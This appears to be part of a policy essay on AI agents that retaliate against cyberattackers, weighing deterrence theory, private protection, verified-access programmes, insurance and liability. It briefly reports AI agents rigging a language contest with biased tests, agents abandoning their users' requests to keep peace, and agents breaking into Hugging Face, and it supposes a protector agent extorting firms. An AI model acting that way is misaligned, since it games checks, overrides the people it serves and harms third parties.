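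A protector that can punish attackers can also threaten people who have attacked nobody. Suppose it tells a company that is not a client to pay $2,000 a year or face a 10% chance of a punishment that would cost $30,000. Paying is cheaper than the $3,000 expected loss from refusing. Outsiders would have trouble proving the extortion, because five of the protector's 13 punishments hit innocent parties even when it is honest, and a sixth would look like another mistake. The armed clients in B could also extort others, but each could reach fewer victims and would be less able to withstand a reprisal.

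### The case that more weapons mean more peace

The strongest defence of widespread retaliation comes from the study of nuclear weapons. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that fear of nuclear war makes governments careful. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War with vague plans because they expected an easy victory. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious because they had little to gain and might lose everything. A state that can destroy an attacker also has less need to conquer territory for safety. Waltz thought it odd that people expected new nuclear states to use nuclear weapons against each other when existing ones never had.

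Waltz's argument seems to fit AI agents poorly, because it depends on costs so large that nobody could miss them. He says that states act with less care when they expect the costs of war to be low. A punishment that does $30,000 in harm, by an agent whose owner bears a quarter of the total damage, looks more like the Crimean War, where the expected costs were low, than the missile crisis. If the argument did apply, the danger of the 20,000 escalation would make it less likely, because adversaries would stay away from armed clients and armed clients would be careful about punishing.

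Waltz also assumed favourable conditions that AI agents lack. He considered it fortunate that nuclear weapons spread slowly, to only seven states in 35 years by his count, because sudden changes can be unsettling. Firms could acquire retaliatory agents within weeks. He also attributed part of the long peace to there being only two great powers, since each knew who threatened it and how strong the other was. He argued that when there are many powers, dangers are harder to trace and miscalculation causes wars. By that reasoning, a few large protectors should be safer than many armed clients, so his work offers doubtful support to anyone defending outcome B.

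The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued against Waltz for decades, most fully in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He holds that new nuclear states lack adequate organisational controls over their weapons. *Arms Control*, a page from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, explains that pessimists like him start from the fact that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, and that these can fail even when leaders are rational. A small firm that has just downloaded a retaliatory agent is an extreme case of a new owner without controls, since it may have no security staff, no one on duty at night, and no procedure for stopping a strike.

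As Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) puts it, Sagan has to be right only once, but Waltz every time. If 40 agents each have a 0.1% chance a year of starting an escalation, the chance of at least one escalation in ten years is about 33%. With 1,000 agents, it is about 63% in a single year. Both figures hold only if the risks are independent and constant. Owners might become more careful after near misses, as the nuclear powers arguably did, or they might grow complacent.

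### Would rival protectors make peace?

In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), the economist David Friedman argues that if people bought protection from private firms instead of relying on a state, rival firms would usually choose arbitration over fighting. If one firm's customer accused another firm's customer of theft, the two firms could fight. But fighting is expensive, and a firm that often fights has to charge more. Two firms that agree in advance on an arbitrator can offer similar protection at a lower price, so competition should favour them.

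His argument works best for disputes between firms that know each other and expect to meet again. Arbitration could help with the mistaken punishments in B, where one business has wrongly blamed another and both would rather settle, but it can't do much about a foreign gang that has no protection firm and no interest in an arbitrator. His argument also requires fighting to be expensive for those who do it. A human security force needs wages and may lose people in a fight, whereas an AI agent is cheap to run. Liability is the main cost that would push an armed client towards arbitration, and in the example the client escapes most of it.

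Anthropic's agents offer some support for Friedman's optimism. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled their fight by agreeing to hold a contest and keep whichever language produced the best-performing program. They came up with this form of arbitration without being told to. The losers accepted the result and let the winner take over the program. But the agent working in Rust had looked for tests that would appear neutral and still favour Rust, and the losers kept the peace by abandoning what their users had asked for. A client that bought a retaliatory agent to defend its interests might object if the agent bargained them away.

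In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that competition between protectors wouldn't last. He considers three outcomes when two protection agencies fight over their customers' disputes. If one agency keeps winning, the loser's customers switch to it. If each wins near its own base, they divide the territory. If they are evenly matched, they eventually agree on a common system of judges to avoid more fighting. In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under a single system of protection. That system then stops outsiders from punishing its members by methods it considers unreliable, and in Nozick's view it owes those outsiders protection in return.

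If he is right, outcome B may be a stage on the way to C. The 40 armed clients would gradually move to whichever seller's agent won the most fights, until one company protected nearly everyone. The harm in B would then be temporary, but it would include the fights that decide the winner, and one escalation during that period would do as much harm as ten years of attacks in A. An agency that came to dominate by winning fights might also be unlikely to be the careful, one-in-a-hundred protector that the example assumes in C.

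The market may not settle this way, because Nozick's agencies share a territory, while attackers on the internet can be anywhere. Open-weight models would also let independent retaliators survive alongside a winning company. Sellers might still consolidate, because evidence from many clients helps a protector trace attackers, and a larger protector can pay for better investigation.

A dominant protector would have more power over its clients than any of the rivals it replaced. A firm's chance of being attacked would rise from 8% back to at least 20% if it left, and its expected losses would rise by $12,000 a year. The protector could raise its price by nearly that much before the firm had a reason to leave, and it would have no competitor to stop it.

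## What can a protector offer its clients instead of punishment?

A protector that refuses to punish can still discourage its clients from acquiring retaliatory agents. A client gains from such an agent only if *L* × (*a*₀ − *a*₁) > *c* + *r*, meaning that its loss from an attack, times the drop in the yearly chance of one, exceeds the agent's price plus the expected cost of using it. A protector or a government can change most of these terms. In the original river-level example, the firm gained $12,000 a year and paid $9,000. An offer worth more than $3,000 a year would therefore have kept the firm as a client, provided it would lose the offer by leaving.

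### What reassures an ally

Allies judge a guarantee largely by the troops stationed with them. Lanoszka thinks a major reason is denial, meaning that troops at the border can hold off an attack until reinforcements arrive, or even defeat it. Without these troops, the ally depends on a threat of nuclear punishment that its protector may not dare to carry out. A protector that doesn't retaliate can therefore still supply much of what reassures allies.

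A protector that offers defence instead of punishment has to supply enough of it. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch said that France needed only one British private, and that the French would make sure he was killed. His death would have pulled Britain into the war. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) argues that such token forces don't deter. It credits a substantial American force with keeping North Korea from invading the South in 1949, and finds that a small one failed to do so in 1950. North Korea's foreign support had also changed by then, so the size of the force may not be the whole explanation.

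A token force deters attackers only if they fear what the protector will do afterwards, so an AI protector that never punishes can't use one. A badge on the river-level firm's website naming its protector would not deter anyone. Spare server capacity for the feed, or engineers on call at night, would lower *a*₀. If they cut the chance of a damaging attack from 20% to 17%, the gain from switching would fall to 9, and the firm would have no reason to leave. If the firm could keep these defences and add retaliation, the chance of a damaging attack would fall both with and without retaliation, and the defences would have to stop a quarter of the remaining attacks to have the same effect.

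Shared planning can restrain an ally as well as reassure it, because a protector that plans and trains with the ally's forces is more likely to notice unwelcome preparations. An American-led command would still control South Korea's forces in wartime, though it gave up peacetime control in 1994. Lanoszka warns against exaggerating this restraint, since agreements on military bases leave most of the host's institutions alone. South Korea also began its secret nuclear programme while American troops were in the country. An AI company that rehearses emergencies with a client's staff might hear of plans for a reprisal, but it wouldn't see an agent running on a separate computer.

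The evidence is weaker for sharing the weapons themselves. Lanoszka cites Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser's finding that nuclear weapons stationed on an ally's territory don't strengthen deterrence, because they are a sunk cost and don't bind the protector's later decisions. A summary of the research from LSE (2014) concludes that public alliance commitments deter better than nuclear deployments abroad. That finding concerns adversaries; the effect of these deployments on proliferation is probably mixed, and nobody has established how far sharing arrangements reassure allies. Hoell (2026) considers a reallocation of nuclear roles that might let one or a few allies have their own weapons, but calls it highly debatable whether this could avoid a cascade of other allies acquiring them.

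Shared control answers Sukin's worry that a protector might do too much. An AI protector could give its client a veto over drastic defensive steps, such as closing the feed to the public, and the chip traders in Zhu and colleagues' experiment liked having a veto. But a veto over defensive steps won't satisfy a client that wants to strike back.

Written promises may be worth more to a firm than to a state. No court can make the United States defend South Korea, but the river-level firm can sue a protector that agrees by contract to respond within an hour and then fails to.

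### Special access for verified defenders

Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model in July 2026 because the hosted models it tried would not process its attack logs. AI companies can remove this reason for leaving by relaxing their filters for customers whose identity they have checked.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to do so before July. OpenAI started in February with automated identity checks and then added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a separate programme that other security professionals could apply to, which covered only the Opus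 and Sonnet models.

The programmes have since grown. In August, Anthropic began to offer the stronger Mythos 5 through tools that return a finished result, such as a suggested repair, but don't let the customer instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can steer the model. On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current terms. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak.

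| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
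| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations seeking Defense Access must confirm their legal identity, use multi-factor login and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The login rules become stricter on December 15. Red Team Access also requires background checks and evidence of genuine security work, and by default covers at most 75 people. OpenAI has required individual members to have a physical security key since October 1.

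Neither company's programme permits reprisals. OpenAI limits members to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, which rules out a competitor's servers. Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. A member allowed to write attack code could still misuse it, which is one reason Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data.

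Defense Access covers the kind of work Hugging Face needed to do. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, and Hugging Face's agents finished their analysis in hours, so a firm would have to join before an attack. Even approved members may get some refusals, since OpenAI's Blue members still get the standard filters on its strongest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The July incident may have hastened these changes, but it can't be their only cause, because Anthropic had already announced in June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that it intended to scale up verification.

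Verified access lowers *a*₀ by helping clients find weaknesses before attackers do, and lowers *L* by helping them recover faster. It also gives the protector some of the leverage that the United States had over its allies, because a client caught planning a reprisal could lose its access.

Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. On June 12, a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company paused both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. Similarly, the United States barely consulted South Korea before seeking troop withdrawals in 1970 and 1977, and Lanoszka traces South Korea's nuclear weapons programme to the first attempt. A prudent client might therefore join a verified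 programme but still keep an open-weight model ready.

Other clients are never given access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, since AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible grounds for refusal, including business outside defence, an identity the company can't confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could compel access. Rejection may make a client more inclined to leave.

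Cost is another barrier, and OpenAI has tried to lower it. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the company's $1 billion in subsidised access and support gives priority to poorly funded defenders, such as community banks and water systems. OpenAI meant the money to last six months, whereas a firm can keep an open-weight model it has downloaded indefinitely.

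### Handing the evidence to the authorities

A protector can also collect evidence and leave punishment to the police and courts. This lowers *a*₀ if attackers fear prosecution. A 5% chance of a $2,000 court penalty would stop the river-level firm's competitor. The protector can raise that chance by keeping logs that a court will accept and by linking attacks on different clients.

This fails when no authority can reach the attacker. A gang in a country that won't extradite its members might put the chance of a penalty at one in a thousand, so the same fine would cost it an expected $2. Better logs hardly help if nobody will make an arrest. The authorities can still seize servers within their reach or help banks stop payments, but the gang can rent new servers. The American programme for supervised private operations addresses this gap, though there is no public sign that any operation has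 begun.

An attacker's agents may not care about prosecution, but the company that runs them probably will. The risk of lawsuits and investigations gives a company like OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a reason to contain them.

### Paying for the damage

Insurance or compensation lowers *L* but doesn't prevent the attack. Suppose an insurer pays half of the river-level firm's $100,000 loss and charges the same premium whichever agent the firm uses. The firm's gain from a retaliatory agent then falls from 12 to 6. Because this is less than the 9 it would pay, the firm keeps its restrained agent.

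Pricing premiums by risk could undo this. A retaliatory agent cuts the chance of attack from 20% to 8%, which saves the insurer 6 a year in expected claims. If the insurer passed that saving on, the firm would gain 12 from switching, just as it did without insurance. An insurer that wants to discourage retaliation would have to withhold the discount, or charge firms with retaliatory agents for the lawsuits and counter-attacks they provoke.

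Compensation might also deter some attacks. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* argues that extra resources from an ally can make a state more willing to fight back, which may deter aggressors. By analogy, a client firm insured against lost income could afford to refuse a ransom, so extortionists would have less to gain. But the firm could also spend the money on a reprisal, or neglect its defences because someone else will pay. To limit these risks, the contract could exclude losses that result from the client's own attacks and require basic precautions.

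Compensation may not be enough for a client that cares about more than money. If stolen medical records end up online, a cheque won't make them private again, and the victim may still want revenge.

### Refusing to deal with attackers

A protector can help its clients cut off anyone who attacks them. The attacker loses future business without anyone breaking into its computers, and the fear of this loss can lower *a*₀.

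Rand, Arbesman and Christakis tested a version of this in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011). They placed 785 people in networks and had them choose each round whether to pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100. Cooperation declined over time when the links were fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled them at random, and when players could reconsider only 10% of possible links after each round. It stayed high when players could reconsider 30%. Players tended to cut links with people who gave nothing and form links with people who gave.

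How quickly victims can exclude an attacker therefore seems to matter. A firm locked into a three-year contract with its attacker resembles the players who could rarely change partners. Players in the experiment also learned how a partner had behaved before they decided whether to keep the link, whereas a victim of a cyberattack often has to guess who did it. An excluded attacker may return under a new name, and a gang that never did business with its victims loses nothing when they exclude it.

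Cutting a link in this experiment both protected the player who cut it and penalised the neighbour. A generous player who cut the link to a selfish neighbour saved 50 units a round, and the neighbour lost 100. Cutting the link still counts as denial, because saving the 50 units is reason enough to do it.

Joint exclusion by many clients is harder to justify. Suppose the competitor earns $300 from dealing with the river-level firm and sees a 5% chance that the firm will catch it and cut it off. The expected loss is $15, which is less than the $50 it expects to gain from an attack. If ten of the protector's other clients, each also worth $300 to the competitor, would cut it off too, the expected loss would rise to $165 and the attack would no longer be profitable. But those ten clients were never attacked, and most of them would be cutting ties to hurt the competitor, which is punishment. Competition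 law may also treat the joint exclusion as an illegal boycott.

A shared blacklist is a milder punishment than hacking back, because clients can resume trade with a company if the protector has wrongly blamed it. Losing trade in the meantime could still ruin a small business, so the protector would need to hear appeals quickly.

### Making retaliatory agents costly to use

Governments can also make retaliation less attractive by holding the owners of retaliatory agents liable for the harm they do, which raises *r*. In the example with 100 clients, the owner of a retaliatory agent bore only about a quarter of the harm it caused. Shifting a little more of that harm onto the owner would be enough to deter the first firm from arming, since it gains only 3 by doing so. Once 40 firms have armed and diverted attacks to the rest, an armed firm is 9 better off than an unarmed one. Liability would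 then have to rise by three times as much to persuade a firm to disarm, so retaliation is easier to discourage before it spreads.

Liability works poorly for rare disasters. An escalation in that example does $20 million in harm, more than a firm could pay if a $100,000 loss would hurt it badly. The firm's owners may ignore costs that other people would bear if it went bankrupt.

Licensing can deal with this by requiring insurance, a bond or proof of competence before anyone uses such an agent. It also raises *c*. Anthropic's Red Team Access already works somewhat like a private licence, and an in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A licence to retaliate would be harder to supervise, because the target won't have agreed to the retaliation. It could also make retaliation respectable and encourage cautious firms that the law now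 deters.

Firms could get around a licence by using open-weight models. Lanoszka thinks sanctions on an ally's nuclear programme can be especially effective when they cut off the technology it needs. But a developer can't cut off access to a model that thousands of people have already copied, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. So a licensing rule might bind careful firms while careless ones download their agents in private.

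This objection is weaker against liability, because a court can order a firm to pay damages for a reprisal whichever model carried it out. A firm that hides its agent to avoid the courts also loses most of the deterrence the agent was meant to provide. Some retaliators will still escape liability because they hide their tracks, have no assets to seize or live where nobody enforces the law.

Banning capable open-weight models would reach more of them, at least until people shared copies from abroad. Such a ban would also have left Hugging Face without the model it used to investigate its intruder.
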